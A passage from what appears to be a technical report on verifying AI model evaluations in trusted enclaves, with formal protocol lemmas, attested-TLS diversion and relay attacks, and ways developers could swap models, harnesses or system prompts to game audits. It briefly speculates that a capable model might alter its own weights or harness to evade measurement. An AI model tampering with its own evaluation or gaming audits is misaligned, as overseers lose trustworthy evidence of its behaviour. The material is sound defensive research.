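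The approval that covers h(W), h(H) and pk(k) together also solves this, if the enclave attaches it to the result. The developer's signature then shows that the developer entered those weights in that run, and the enclave's signature shows how they scored. If the enclave only named the developer, the developer could still claim that somebody had stolen the enclave's key and forged the whole message.

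One signed result can establish both credit and responsibility for an outside reader, but the enclave's signature must cover the developer's name, and the developer must also sign the result. The reference protocol's result meets neither requirement, so it establishes neither credit nor responsibility.

Even then the developer may argue that the test was unfair. A regulator can check the 12% using only hashes and signatures, but it can't judge whether the questions were reasonable unless the evaluator shows it T. Similarly, a customer in Guttman's protocol who wants to hold a merchant to an order has to show a third party what was in the order, so that the third party can recompute the hash that the merchant signed.

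The two goals also need different formal models. Abadi notes that a proof about honest participants may establish responsibility but not credit, because honest participants do not try to take credit for other people's messages. A model with a single developer, `'D'`, has nobody who could steal the credit. Testing for credit theft requires a model with at least two developers, one of whom the attacker can control.

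### Proofs that hold because nothing happens

Like a secrecy claim, `integrity_E` is vacuously true if the protocol can never run to the end. Suppose a modeller mistakenly has the evaluator compare c with `com(s, T)` instead of `com(T, s)`. These are different terms, so the comparison always fails and the evaluator never accepts a result. Tamarin then proves `integrity_E`, and would also prove any other claim about every accepted result, such as that it is 100%.

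Sabanic and colleagues guard against this with an extra lemma, which requires that some execution reaches the point where the user trusts a result. For the reference protocol, an executability lemma of this kind is:

```
lemma executable:
  exists-trace
  "Ex m pk1 w hH c nD nE r #i #j.
      Accept('E', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i
    & Accept('D', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ j
    & not (Ex #x. RevealVendor() @ x)
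    & not (Ex A #x. RevealParty(A) @ x)
    & not (Ex m2 pk2 #x. RevealEnclave(m2, pk2) @ x)"
```

The keyword `exists-trace` makes Tamarin search for one execution that fits the formula. Without it, the lemma would require every execution to contain two acceptances, which is false because an execution can stop after its first step. The last three lines rule out stolen keys. Without them, Tamarin might satisfy the lemma with a run the attacker forged using the vendor's key, even if two honest parties could never finish.

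In ProVerif, the modeller queries `event(Accept(...))` on its own. The tool treats this as the claim that the event never happens, so the modeller hopes for the answer "false".

Injectivity can be tested only if the model allows more than one acceptance. Modellers sometimes add a restriction that lets a rule fire only once, such as `OnlyOnce` in the Tamarin manual. If it applies to the evaluator's final step, the evaluator can never accept twice, and the uniqueness clause holds even in a protocol without nonces. A second executability lemma should therefore state that there is an execution in which the evaluator accepts two results at different times.

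## Binding the result to particular weights and a particular harness

An attestation report identifies the software that an enclave loaded at the start. The weights, the test items and often the harness arrive later, so the measurement m does not cover them. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, each party checks the enclave's signed hash before uploading its code and assets. Schnabl and colleagues use the same order because their enclave can need memory several times the size of its starting image, so weights and datasets have to be loaded at runtime.

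Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model altered its own weights or harness, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This would require the enclave to keep measuring the weights while it runs, because a hash taken at the start cannot detect later changes.

Something inside the enclave therefore has to hash the material loaded later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), not to be confused with Schnabl and colleagues' *Attestable Audits*, describes a Linux facility that hashes files as programs open them and adds each hash to an append-only register. The signed report can then authenticate the whole list. In the reference protocol, the measured software hashes W and H, commits to T, and signs these values together with the result.

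Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the register method on an emulated security chip. One register held a digest representing the model, and the chip signed the registers together with a nonce and the hash of an outcome. When Sokolov changed the model digest, the signature still verified, but the register no longer matched its expected value. A forged outcome failed the signature check. The digest did not come from a real model, so the trial shows only that these checks work.

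### Moving one field out of the signature

Binding is the claim that whoever accepts a result agrees with the enclave on the full signed tuple. The two parties can make up for some missing fields with what they already know. A regulator who receives the attestation report and the signed result from the developer cannot, so the claim should cover outside readers too:

```
lemma binding:
  "All A m pk1 w hH c nD nE r #i.
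      Accept(A, m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i
   ==> (Ex W H T s #j.
            Run('mOK', pk1, W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ j
          & m = 'mOK'  &  w = h(W)  &  hH = h(H)  &  c = com(T, s))
     | (Ex #x. RevealVendor() @ x)
     | (Ex #x. RevealEnclave('mOK', pk1) @ x)"
```

`A` can be the developer, the evaluator or a regulator. Since many readers may accept one result, this is non-injective agreement in Lowe's hierarchy.

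Sending a field next to the signed message instead of inside it is the easiest way to see what the field contributes. The reader can still record a value in `Accept`, but an attacker can now change that value. The last column of the table assumes that nobody has stolen a party's signing key.

| Field outside the signature | Substitution that now succeeds | What fails in `binding` | Party to the run that it also deceives |
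|---|---|---|---|
| `m` | The developer boots its own software, which signs a score of 98% for a test that never ran, and writes `'mOK'` next to it | There is no `Run` | Both |
| `h(W)` | The developer submits a more cautious model and attaches the hash of the model it sells | `w = h(W)` | The evaluator |
| `h(H)` | The developer takes a score from a harness that leaves out unparsed answers and attaches the hash of a stricter one | `hH = h(H)` | Neither |
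| `com(T,s)` | The developer takes a score on an old, easy test and attaches the commitment to a harder one | `c = com(T, s)` | The developer, if a dishonest evaluator makes the swap |

The measurement m appears in both the attestation report and the result. Moving m out of only the result does no harm, because the report ties m to pk(k) and only the holder of k can sign the result. The attack in the table works only if neither signature covers m. The formal model represents the developer's software as `RevealEnclave('mBad', pk(k))`, which is not among the lemma's exceptions. An honest party would also send its secrets to such software, so `secrecy_W` fails too.

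The signature needs to cover `h(H)` because a regulator never sees the two parties' approvals and has no other evidence of which harness ran. Leaving out the field would not mislead either party, since the enclave runs only a harness that both have approved. Tamarin would still prove `integrity_E` without the field, so that proof does not show that the field is redundant.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for their design:

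- G1, model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- G2, audit verifiability: outputs belong to an approved version of the audit.
- G3, confidentiality: the weights and the audit data stay secret.
- G4, transparency: the digests of the enclave image, the model and the audit are public, along with build steps that others can verify.
- G5, statelessness: nothing from one user's prompts remains for the next session.
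- G6, output verifiability: a user can authenticate the model's later answers.

The attackers may control the network or the machine itself. If they control the machine, they can take snapshots of memory and roll the enclave back to an earlier state.

The design has three steps, each run in its own enclave. Each enclave makes a new key pair and attests to its public key, and the parties encrypt their material to that key.

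1. In the optional prepare step, the developer sends W. The enclave compresses it into a quantised version, Wq, and returns this to the developer in encrypted form. It publishes an attestation of h(W) and h(Wq) in a public log.
2. In the audit step, the developer sends Wq and the auditor sends H and T. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox and publishes r, together with an attestation of h(Wq) and a single hash over H and T.
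3. In the inference step, a new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads a model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match. A user then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives an answer x, with an attestation that covers h(W), p, x and r.

The shared hashes link the three steps:

```
prepare      h(W)   h(Wq)
audit               h(Wq)   h(H+T)   r
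inference    h(W)                    r   p   x
```

A user can start from the answer x, find h(W) in its attestation, look up the Wq that came from W, and arrive at the score. Each link depends on a different enclave, so the user has to check three measurements. They must also check the signatures on the earlier attestations, because in the published pseudocode the inference enclave downloads them without verifying them.

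The audit step of the pseudocode is itself open to an omitted-field attack. The paper's text describes the attestation as binding r, but the signature in the pseudocode covers only the hashes of the model and the audit. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, r would be sent unsigned alongside the attestation, and anyone who could alter the entry on its way to the log could change r from 51% to 91%.

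Leaving out the honesty conditions and the fields that play no part, G1, G2 and G6 become these correspondences:

```
G1   Accept(w, a, r) @ i
       ==>  Run(W, H, T, r) @ j  &  w = h(W)

G2   Accept(w, a, r) @ i
       ==>  Run(W, H, T, r) @ j  &  a = h(H+T)  &  Approved(a) @ k

G6   UserAccept(w, p, x, r) @ i
       ==>  Answer(W, p, x) @ j  &  w = h(W)  &  Run(W, H, T, r) @ k
```

`Approved` records that the regulator approved an audit, `Answer` records that an enclave answered a prompt, and `UserAccept` records that a user accepted the answer.

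The paper argues for each of these goals in a sentence or two, from the general properties of attestation. It has no formal model, and its protocols deliberately leave out replay prevention and key rotation. Writing out the formulas exposes two gaps. For G2, no message in the three steps carries the regulator's approval, so a user has to learn elsewhere which audit hash was approved. For G6, the paper's conclusion that a verified reply comes from the audited model with score r is not quite true if the developer audits Wq but deploys W. The `Run` event then contains Wq, and the formula needs a further event recording that an enclave made Wq from W. The user learns that a compressed copy of the deployed model scored r.

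Schnabl and colleagues intend the prepare step to convince others that auditing Wq is a valid approximation of auditing W. The hashes prove where Wq came from, but only experiments can show how closely it behaves like W. The paper's results are mixed. Counting only parsed answers, a 4-bit model scored 56.2% on MMLU and an 8-bit model 57.5%, and they gave toxic replies to 2.4% and 2.2% of 500 prompts, respectively. However, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 points below the 16-bit version when unparsed answers counted as wrong. In a test for dangerous knowledge, such a gap would understate the risk, because the audited copy would look less capable than the deployed model.

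### What a hash of the weights identifies

A hash of W commits to a specific string of bits, so `h(W)` changes if the developer saves the same numbers in another file format, even though the model behaves identically.

The opposite case, where a model's behaviour changes while `h(W)` stays the same, is more serious. The developer can change the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, or the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. It can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the base model, or round the weights to a lower precision as they load. For example, a developer could pass a biosecurity test with a system prompt that forbids any discussion of pathogens, then sell the same weights, with the same hash, without that prompt.

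"The model the public uses" therefore means a whole configuration. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) hashes the weights and, separately, the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model reads. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* measures the base weights together with the adapter and signs the system prompt with every answer. If the prompt is secret, its owner publishes a commitment that others can compare with the attested hash.

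Let C be the tuple of weights, adapter, tokenizer, system prompt, precision, sampling settings and inference code. If C takes the place of W in `Run`, the claim that links the evaluated model to the deployed one is:

```
UserAccept(g, p, x, r) @ i
  ==>  Ex C H T s m pk1 nD nE #j #k.
         Serve(C, p, x) @ j  &  g = h(C)
       & Run(m, pk1, C, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ k
```

If a user accepts the answer x to the prompt p as coming from a model that scored r, then the service produced x using some configuration C, and an enclave evaluated the same C and obtained r. The honesty condition must list the keys of both the serving enclave and the evaluation enclave.

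Requiring the same C is often too strict. Developers edit system prompts frequently, and an evaluator may want to test a model with its safety filters off. The claim can then require the same weights and list the permitted differences. Readers have to judge whether the score still applies, because a change to the system prompt can matter more than a small change to the weights.

The claim also needs evidence about the service, which an attestation from the evaluation cannot provide. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, discuss "fairwashing", in which a provider serves a biased model to users and shows an unbiased one to auditors. The 2026 pilot attested the enclave where the test ran, but readers of its results have to take Google's word that the public service runs the same Gemini weights.

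Running the service in an attested enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would close this gap. Anchuri and colleagues offer a method that needs no enclave. The server commits to the value every neuron took while producing an answer. The client picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks each neuron on the path against the certified weights. This takes the server milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test caught every substitution between models that behaved very differently.

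The security definition covers only such large differences, so a model that differs from the certified one on a few rare prompts might pass. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer with secret weights may not accept. The client also needs a way to look up individual weights, so instead of `h(W)`, the evaluation enclave would have to sign a commitment that the developer can open one weight at a time.

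### What belongs in the harness

The hash of H is useful only if H contains everything other than W and T that affects the score. For example, Schnabl and colleagues ran MMLU with a temperature of 0.25 and an instruction to answer with a single letter, and their program skips any prompt longer than the limit they set of 4,096 tokens. With long, secret test items, two harnesses that differ only in this limit would score different subsets of the same T.

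In the evaluation procedure of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the signature covers the name of the operation and hashes of the weights, the tokenizer, the test set and the score. It has no field for the settings, so it covers them only if the measured software fixes them and nobody can pass them in at runtime.

A grading model is part of the harness too. Schnabl and colleagues used a small language model to decide which replies were toxic, and a different grader would have produced a different rate from the same replies. H should therefore include a hash of the grader's weights. *Trusted Model Environment* similarly uses a monitor model to check answers for leaks. The enclave signs the monitor's identity, the attested answer and the verdict together, and an evaluation enclave could do the same with a grade. In AVERI's run, staff graded the answers outside the enclave, so an enclave signature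 could cover at most the answers, and readers would have to trust AVERI for any score.

Random seeds matter to readers who want to repeat a run. Schnabl and colleagues list the seed 1337 for every task, yet their scores still varied between machine set-ups. Sokolov explains that a seed may not be enough because the random number generator has to restart from it under a fixed algorithm, and even then, processors that add numbers in parallel can round differently when the order of addition changes. H also has to fix the numerical software and the type of hardware to make a score repeatable, but binding does not require any of these steps.

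External calls are harder to handle. Suppose H sends each answer to a grader at a web address. The hash of H covers the address but not the grader's model, so it stays the same if the company running the grader replaces that model. In the formal model, the enclave computes `eval(W, H, T, y)`, where y is a network input that the attacker can choose. The lemma `binding` still holds, because `Run` records whatever r the enclave computes. A harness should therefore either make no external calls or accept replies only from a grader that it has attested itself.

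Test data can enter in the same way. *ManaTEE*, by Sun and Choi, describes an open-source framework from TikTok that signs an evaluation's results together with a nonce and hashes of the model and evaluation script. If the script downloads its benchmark by name, none of these values determines which questions the benchmark contains.

### Designs that sign weights, inputs and outputs together

Several recent designs sign most of the tuple. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for a related problem, in which a public agency uses a secret model and a secret rubric to score grant applications.

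| Design | Weights | Harness | Test items or input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Hash | One hash shared with the test items | One hash shared with the harness | Signed according to the text, but not in the pseudocode |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Hashes of weights and tokenizer | Name of the operation, and the measured software | Hash | Hash |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | Hash of weights with adapter | System prompt, with a separate signature for the monitor | Hash | Hash |
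| Bicakci | Part of the measurement | Rubric and prompt template, as part of the measurement | Hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the full model input | Output and its hash |
| Sun and Choi | Hash | Hash of the script | Only if the script contains them | Signed |

Bicakci's design needs several input hashes because software outside the enclave first strips hidden instructions from the application. An auditor can check the file the applicant submitted against the hash of the original, then repeat the cleaning.

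The design also adds the approval that *Attestable Audits* lacks. The agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, rubric, prompt template and software, and publishes it in a public log when it adopts the policy, so it cannot later redefine what it approved. Bicakci notes a conflict of interest if the agency maintains this list itself and would prefer an independent body to do so. In a two-party evaluation, a list that both parties sign before the run would serve the same purpose.

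A hash must also match the data the enclave used. Large datasets often stay on the host's disk, where the host could change a question after the enclave has hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore have the enclave hash each record, together with its position, as it reads the record, and multiply the hashes. The product does not depend on the reading order, but it changes if the host alters or swaps any record. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this made the evaluation about 11% slower, compared with 2.5% when the whole dataset fitted in protected memory.

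Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled their protocol in Tamarin and proved that any input named in an accepted attestation had earlier entered the enclave. This proof is a weaker test of the signature than it seems. In the published rules, the verifier takes the operation and the input from an internal fact that the signing step leaves behind, so its values always match the enclave's. The lemma would still hold if a modeller deleted the input's hash from both the signed data and the verifier's check. A stricter model would let the verifier receive its claimed values from the attacker, as a regulator does in practice, and connect them to the enclave only through the signature.

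### Reproducible builds

Every claim so far contains the constant `'mOK'`, which in Tamarin is assumed to stand for software that somebody has inspected. Imamura points out that when a supplier keeps its program closed and publishes only the expected hash, nobody else can confirm this assumption.

A reproducible build removes this dependence on the supplier because anyone who compiles the public source gets the same measurement. Trask and colleagues explain that an evaluator need not compile the source personally. One honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing the mismatch.

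In a formal model, a reproducible build lets each party check for itself that `m = build(src)`, where `src` is the source it has read. Without a reproducible build, the party relies on whoever published `m`, and the honesty condition has to include that publisher.

The 2026 pilot lacked a reproducible build for the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the expected measurements and the source code, and outsiders have validated its build process. But AVERI could use a matching measurement to confirm only that the machine was running the image Google had published, not that this image came from the public source.

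Google's services also signed and verified the pilot's attestation report, whereas in the reference protocol each party checks the hardware vendor's signature itself. A model of the pilot therefore needs further exceptions for a dishonest image builder and a dishonest verification service. Google filled both roles and was also the developer, so AVERI's version of `integrity_E` would hold only with an exception for `RevealParty('D')`. The evaluator's claim is meant to hold without that exception, although with it the claim still protects AVERI against outsiders.

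AVERI could avoid relying on the verification service by checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures directly. For the build, Imamura describes the attestable build, a technique by Hugenroth and colleagues (2025). An enclave runs the compiler and signs the hashes of the source and the build settings, along with the measurement of the finished program. The settings can stay secret, so they could include the private signing keys that Google's builds take as input. The software in the building enclave must itself be public or reproducible, or the same problem arises for that software, and a malicious compiler inside the enclave would defeat the scheme.

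Imamura's own proposal extends this to code that the owner will not publish. An enclave runs agreed analysis tools on the secret source and signs the results together with the source's hash. In the pilot, AVERI could have used this to confirm that Google's closed inference code had passed a particular check, without seeing the code. Imamura's prototype ran only Bandit, a tool that searches Python programs for common security mistakes. A clean Bandit report is much weaker evidence than a proof that the code cannot leak T.

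## Binding the attestation to the connection and the machine

A party that trusts an enclave's software still has to deliver its secret there over a network that an attacker may control. Before sending W or T, it needs to know who can decrypt what it sends, and it may also care whose machine the enclave runs on. These are separate claims:

- The endpoint claim is that the enclave described in the attestation report holds the keys at the far end of the connection.
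- The machine claim is that this enclave runs on a particular machine, or on one that a particular organisation operates.

Either claim can fail without the other. In a diversion, the party connects to a genuine enclave running the right software, but on the wrong machine. In a relay, an attacker obtains a genuine report, perhaps from the right machine, and presents it on a connection whose keys the attacker holds.

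### The endpoint claim in the reference protocol

The developer in the reference protocol encrypts W directly to the public key in the report, so its endpoint claim is short:

```
lemma endpoint_D:
  "All W h1 m pk1 nD nE #i.
      DevSend(W, h1, m, pk1, nD, nE) @ i
   ==> (Ex #b #j.
            Boot('mOK', pk1) @ b  &  Report('mOK', pk1, nD, nE) @ j
          & m = 'mOK'  &  b < j  &  j < i)
     | (Ex #x. RevealVendor() @ x)"
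```

If the developer has encrypted W to `pk1`, then the trusted software created `pk1` in a genuine enclave, and the hardware reported that key together with the developer's nonce before the developer sent anything. The evaluator's version replaces `DevSend` with `EvalSend`. The exceptions don't include `RevealEnclave`, because stealing a key does not change where it was made. For the same reason, the lemma does not establish that the enclave is still the only holder of the key, which `secrecy_W` covers.

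The claim holds because the key in the report is also the key that decrypts W. Most real systems use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, in which the server signs with one key and decrypts with others. A report that covers only the signing key doesn't prove that the attested machine holds the decryption keys.

### Names and measurements

In an evaluation over TLS, the developer or evaluator is the client and the enclave is the server. They set up a connection in four steps, called the handshake:

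1. The client picks a secret x and sends the public value g^x in a message called ClientHello.
2. The server picks a secret y and replies with g^y in ServerHello. Both sides can now compute g^xy, the Diffie–Hellman secret, which nobody can compute from g^x and g^y alone. They derive handshake keys from it and encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends a certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a closing message called Finished.
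4. The client checks these and sends its own Finished. Both sides then switch to application keys, which protect the actual data, such as W.

The certificate identifies the server. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, compares it with an attestation report. In the notation used here, the two are:

```
certificate         =  (name, pkLT)  signed by a certificate authority
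attestation report  =  (m, pkEK)     signed by the hardware
```

The long-term key pkLT belongs to a named server, while the enclave generates its own ephemeral key, pkEK. A certificate therefore identifies a server but not the software running on it. Attested TLS protocols add attestation reports to TLS. Some of them used the report instead of the certificate, although a report identifies only the software and not whose server runs it.

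### Diversion to another machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) analyses two such protocols. The enclave obtains its report before the handshake in Intel's RA-TLS, and during the handshake in TLS-a, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In both protocols, the server sends the report in place of the certificate and signs the handshake with its ephemeral key.

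As a result, the client never checks the server's name. The hostname is not part of the measurement, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave, even if the client asked for a particular host.

Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, gives the ProVerif results, using an interoperable version of RA-TLS:

| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
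|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the report | Holds | Holds |
| The report is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attacker does not know the client's traffic key | Holds | Holds |
| The server is the one the client wanted | Fails | Fails |
| The report belongs to this connection's secrets | Fails | Fails |
| Both sides agree on all TLS and attestation values | Fails | Fails |

The attacker in this model can steal the hardware's attestation key, the server's ephemeral key or its long-term key, and can exploit weak cryptography. Each ordinary security goal has its own honesty condition, which specifies the compromises under which the goal is allowed to fail. For server authentication, these are theft of the attestation key, theft of the ephemeral key, and weak cryptography. Both protocols fail this goal even when none of the three occurs, so diversion doesn't require any of them. The model assumes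 that the client knows the correct measurement and the hardware's real public key, and it doesn't cover software that changes after the hardware has measured it.

The traffic key stays secret after a diversion because the other enclave is genuine too, but the attacker can choose which machine receives the connection. Sardar and colleagues point out that one compromised enclave anywhere could break the security of every attested TLS connection. An attacker who owns a suitable server and an interposer, the device used in TEE.fail, can spend as long as needed attacking that server and then divert clients to it.

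The reference protocol has the same weakness because its report contains no machine identifier, and a proof of `secrecy_W` does not expose this weakness. Suppose the attacker boots the trusted software at home, the developer sends W there, and the attacker extracts the enclave's key from memory. The trace contains `RevealEnclave('mOK', pk1)`, which is on the lemma's list of exceptions. Tamarin therefore reports that the claim holds, even though W would have stayed secret if the developer had insisted on a guarded data centre.

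Sardar proposes that attestation should augment server authentication rather than replace it. The server would present a certificate for its name and a report for its software. Sardar tested five ways to do this within the handshake. All five restored server authentication and agreement on the parameters, but only one tied the report to any of the connection's secrets. That design added a value derived from the handshake to the signed report, but it did not tie the report to the application key.

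### Three correlation goals

Restoring the certificate stops diversion but does not settle the endpoint claim. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), presented at the ESORICS security conference, studied this problem for protocols that attest during the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ProVerif model starts from a version with diversion already fixed, so any attack found in the model is separate from diversion. The model covers only server authentication, which is what matters when a developer or evaluator connects to an enclave.

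Each goal has the same form:

```
ClientState(ev, key1) @ i  &  ServerState(ev, key2) @ j   ==>   key1 = key2
```

`ev` is the attestation report, which this literature calls evidence. If the client and the server each associate a secret with the same report, the two secrets must be equal. The three goals apply this formula to different secrets.

| Goal | Secret | What TLS derives it from |
|---|---|---|
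| Diffie–Hellman correlation | g^xy | g^x and g^y |
| Handshake correlation | The client's handshake key | g^xy and the two hello messages |
| Application correlation | The client's application key | g^xy and all messages up to the server's Finished |

Sardar and colleagues prove that application correlation implies handshake correlation, which in turn implies Diffie–Hellman correlation. With ideal cryptography, two parties can derive the same application key only from the same g^xy and the same messages (see the last column of the table). Those messages begin with the two hellos, so the parties also have the same handshake key. Equal handshake keys likewise imply equal values of g^xy. The converse fails because two parties can share g^xy and still disagree about later messages.

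A developer needs application correlation because the application key protects W. The client uses its handshake key only to encrypt its own Finished message.

A correlation goal is weaker than the agreement claims used for results because it has two events on the left of the arrow and doesn't require either to happen. If an attacker forges a report, no server ever records it, so all three goals hold trivially. They are useful only alongside a claim that the report is genuine.

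For a version of the reference protocol that runs over TLS, it is simpler to combine the two in one correspondence. Let `kc` be the application key under which the developer sends W, and let `EnclaveKey` record that an enclave has derived it:

```
DevSend(W, h1, m, kc, nD, nE) @ i
   ==>  Ex #j.  EnclaveKey('mOK', kc, nD, nE) @ j  &  j < i
```

The honesty condition then shows how good the binding is. It should list theft of the vendor's key. If it also has to list theft of the enclave's signing key, the report is bound to that key and not to the connection.

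### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

An attestation report has a field that the enclave's software can set to any value, and the designs differ in what they put there. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, IETF draft, 26 November 2026) lists the ProVerif results for seven choices and a proposed repair. The early exporter is a value that TLS derives from the ClientHello, which contains g^x.

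| Contents of the field | Diffie–Hellman correlation | Handshake correlation | Application correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Client's attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
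| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Proposed repair | Holds | Holds | Fails |

A nonce proves that a report is recent but does not identify the connection it was made for. Combining a nonce with a public key was popular in practice. The draft says this approach was used by Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated specification for private AI processing. Cocos AI is the closest of these to confidential model evaluation because it lets several parties compute jointly inside a confidential virtual machine.

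No entry in the last column holds, because a server that attests during the handshake must send its report before its Finished message, and the application key depends on that message. Sardar and colleagues conclude that application correlation may be impossible within the handshake without additional assumptions.

### Does a relay need a stolen key?

The public record of the vulnerability, reproduced in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, describes an attacker who may be able to extract the ephemeral TLS key and can then relay the session. One objection is that an attacker who can extract keys from an enclave has already defeated it. *TEE Anchor* builds on this objection, arguing that if the attestation report covers connection-specific data such as the server's certificate, a relay requires a leaked private key. Because the paper sets aside software bugs and unknown firmware flaws, it treats a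 leak as requiring physical access, which guarding the machine prevents.

The objection does not apply to designs that put only a nonce in the field, since those reports are not bound to any key. For the others, Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker may learn the key without reading the enclave's memory. The random number generator may be poor, its state may have been cloned or rolled back, the software may be faulty, or an outsider may have supplied the key. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but acknowledge that it does not show a break in any particular attested TLS system. The hardware signs whatever the software puts in the field, so a valid report does not prove that only the enclave has the private key. Sardar and colleagues add that the relay works even if the hash function and the Diffie–Hellman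 group are strong.

The reply is convincing for a key that leaks once and stays in use. A report tied to the connection would prevent someone who obtained the key last week from receiving this week's weights. The reply is less convincing for an attacker who can read the enclave's memory at will, because W will soon be in that memory too, where better binding cannot protect it. The reference protocol limits the damage from a leaked key in another way, by making a new key for each boot and running only one evaluation per boot.

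### How severe the findings are

The flaw has a score of 7.5 out of 10 in its CVE record and, according to Sardar and colleagues, 7.8 in Cocos AI's own advisory. They also list many later flaws in systems that attest during the handshake, including thirteen with CVE scores of 9.1 and one with 9.6. They call such attestation one of the weakest links in confidential computing.

These totals overstate the relay problem, because the list also covers authorisation, key storage and data parsing. The flaw scored 9.6 is in Contrast's policies, which did not detect every substituted software image. One of the 9.1 scores is for a Cocos AI flaw on AMD hardware that let the client accept a report whose field was empty. A symbolic model in which the client always checks the field would not find this coding error. The draft's comparison with hardware attacks is also a poor guide to danger, because it lists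 TEE.fail without a score.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from the vendor Anjuna, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in that reading, but the ProVerif results support it, since the report's integrity held in both original protocols and all five repairs Sardar tested.

Several suppliers have changed or withdrawn their designs. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges that the relay finding applies to its platform, and version 0.9.0 attests after the handshake instead. According to the November draft, the software company Privasys has made the same change, the consortium has archived its project, and the designers of TLS-a have withdrawn it. The draft describes Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable.

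### Attesting after the handshake

As a fix, Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing an ordinary TLS handshake first and attesting afterwards. In the flow Sardar describes, the client checks the server's certificate as usual, then sends a request containing a value that is unique within the connection. The enclave obtains a report that covers this value and some exported keying material, which both ends derive from the connection's secrets. It returns the report with its certificate and a new signature, and the client sends its secret only after checking everything.

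This takes one extra round trip, which is negligible compared with the time needed to upload a model. The report can depend on the whole handshake because the server has already sent its Finished message. Sardar and colleagues believe this achieves application correlation, but they don't report a ProVerif result for it.

Other designs keep attestation inside the handshake but bind it to the current session. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues) starts from the requirement that a secure channel must end inside the enclave. Its protocol keeps the ordinary certificate and ties the attestation report to the Diffie–Hellman secret and the handshake, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

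Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which needs no changes to the TLS software. A program inside the enclave watches for the server's public value g^y, checks that a live local connection produced it, and puts a hash of g^y in the attestation report. On the client's computer, a filter lets the ClientHello through but holds all later messages until it has checked that the report is valid and that its hash matches the g^y the client received. The server still presents its normal certificate, so an attacker who steals the certificate's private key can impersonate the server by name but cannot obtain a matching report for the attacker's own g^y.

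The paper proves by hand that an attacker with only the certificate's key can recover a random ℓ-bit secret with probability at most 2^−ℓ plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the approved software keeps y inside the enclave and that the attacker has no accepted enclave that leaks its contents. It therefore addresses relays, but not diversion to a machine the attacker can open up.

Sardar and colleagues argue that the report must include something derived from a shared secret, while TLSLatch includes only g^y, which is public. The disagreement is narrow because copying g^y does not help an attacker who lacks y, and an attacker who has y can compute g^xy and would defeat either design. However, the TLSLatch report does not include evidence that the enclave received the same client message. TLSLatch relies on its trusted observer and the normal TLS checks for that.

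TLSLatch also has a batch mode, which lets data through immediately and confirms many connections later. This would be unsuitable for W or T, because the check could fail after the party has already sent the secret. The proof excludes resumed connections, so a developer who uploads weights over several connections should use a full handshake and a new report for each.

The 2026 pilot streamed its material over TLS tunnels. According to its description, the enclave creates a key at boot and embeds it in the attestation report. The tunnels may have met different correlation goals depending on how they used that key, so these details are not evidence that the pilot was vulnerable.

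### Whose machine it is

An ordinary certificate supports a claim about which machine the connection reached only if its private key stays on that machine. Sardar models it that way, with a long-term key in a secure component of each physical server. If a company copies one key to a hundred servers, the certificate proves only that the connection reached one of those servers or someone who stole the key.

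*TEE Anchor* ties the claim to the processor. Each current server chip has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation report or in the vendor's certificate for the chip's signing key. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for this identifier, and the client checks that it matches the one in the report or the vendor's certificate. In tests on Intel hardware this added about 5 milliseconds. A signing key stolen from another chip does not help the attacker, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the other chip's identifier.

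To state the machine claim, the reference protocol needs a chip identifier `id` in the report and a separate signing key for each chip. `RevealVendor` then splits into `RevealRoot`, for the vendor's certification key, and `RevealChip(id)`, for a single chip's key. `Endorse` records that the organisation O has certified a chip, and `BootOn` adds the chip to the `Boot` event:

```
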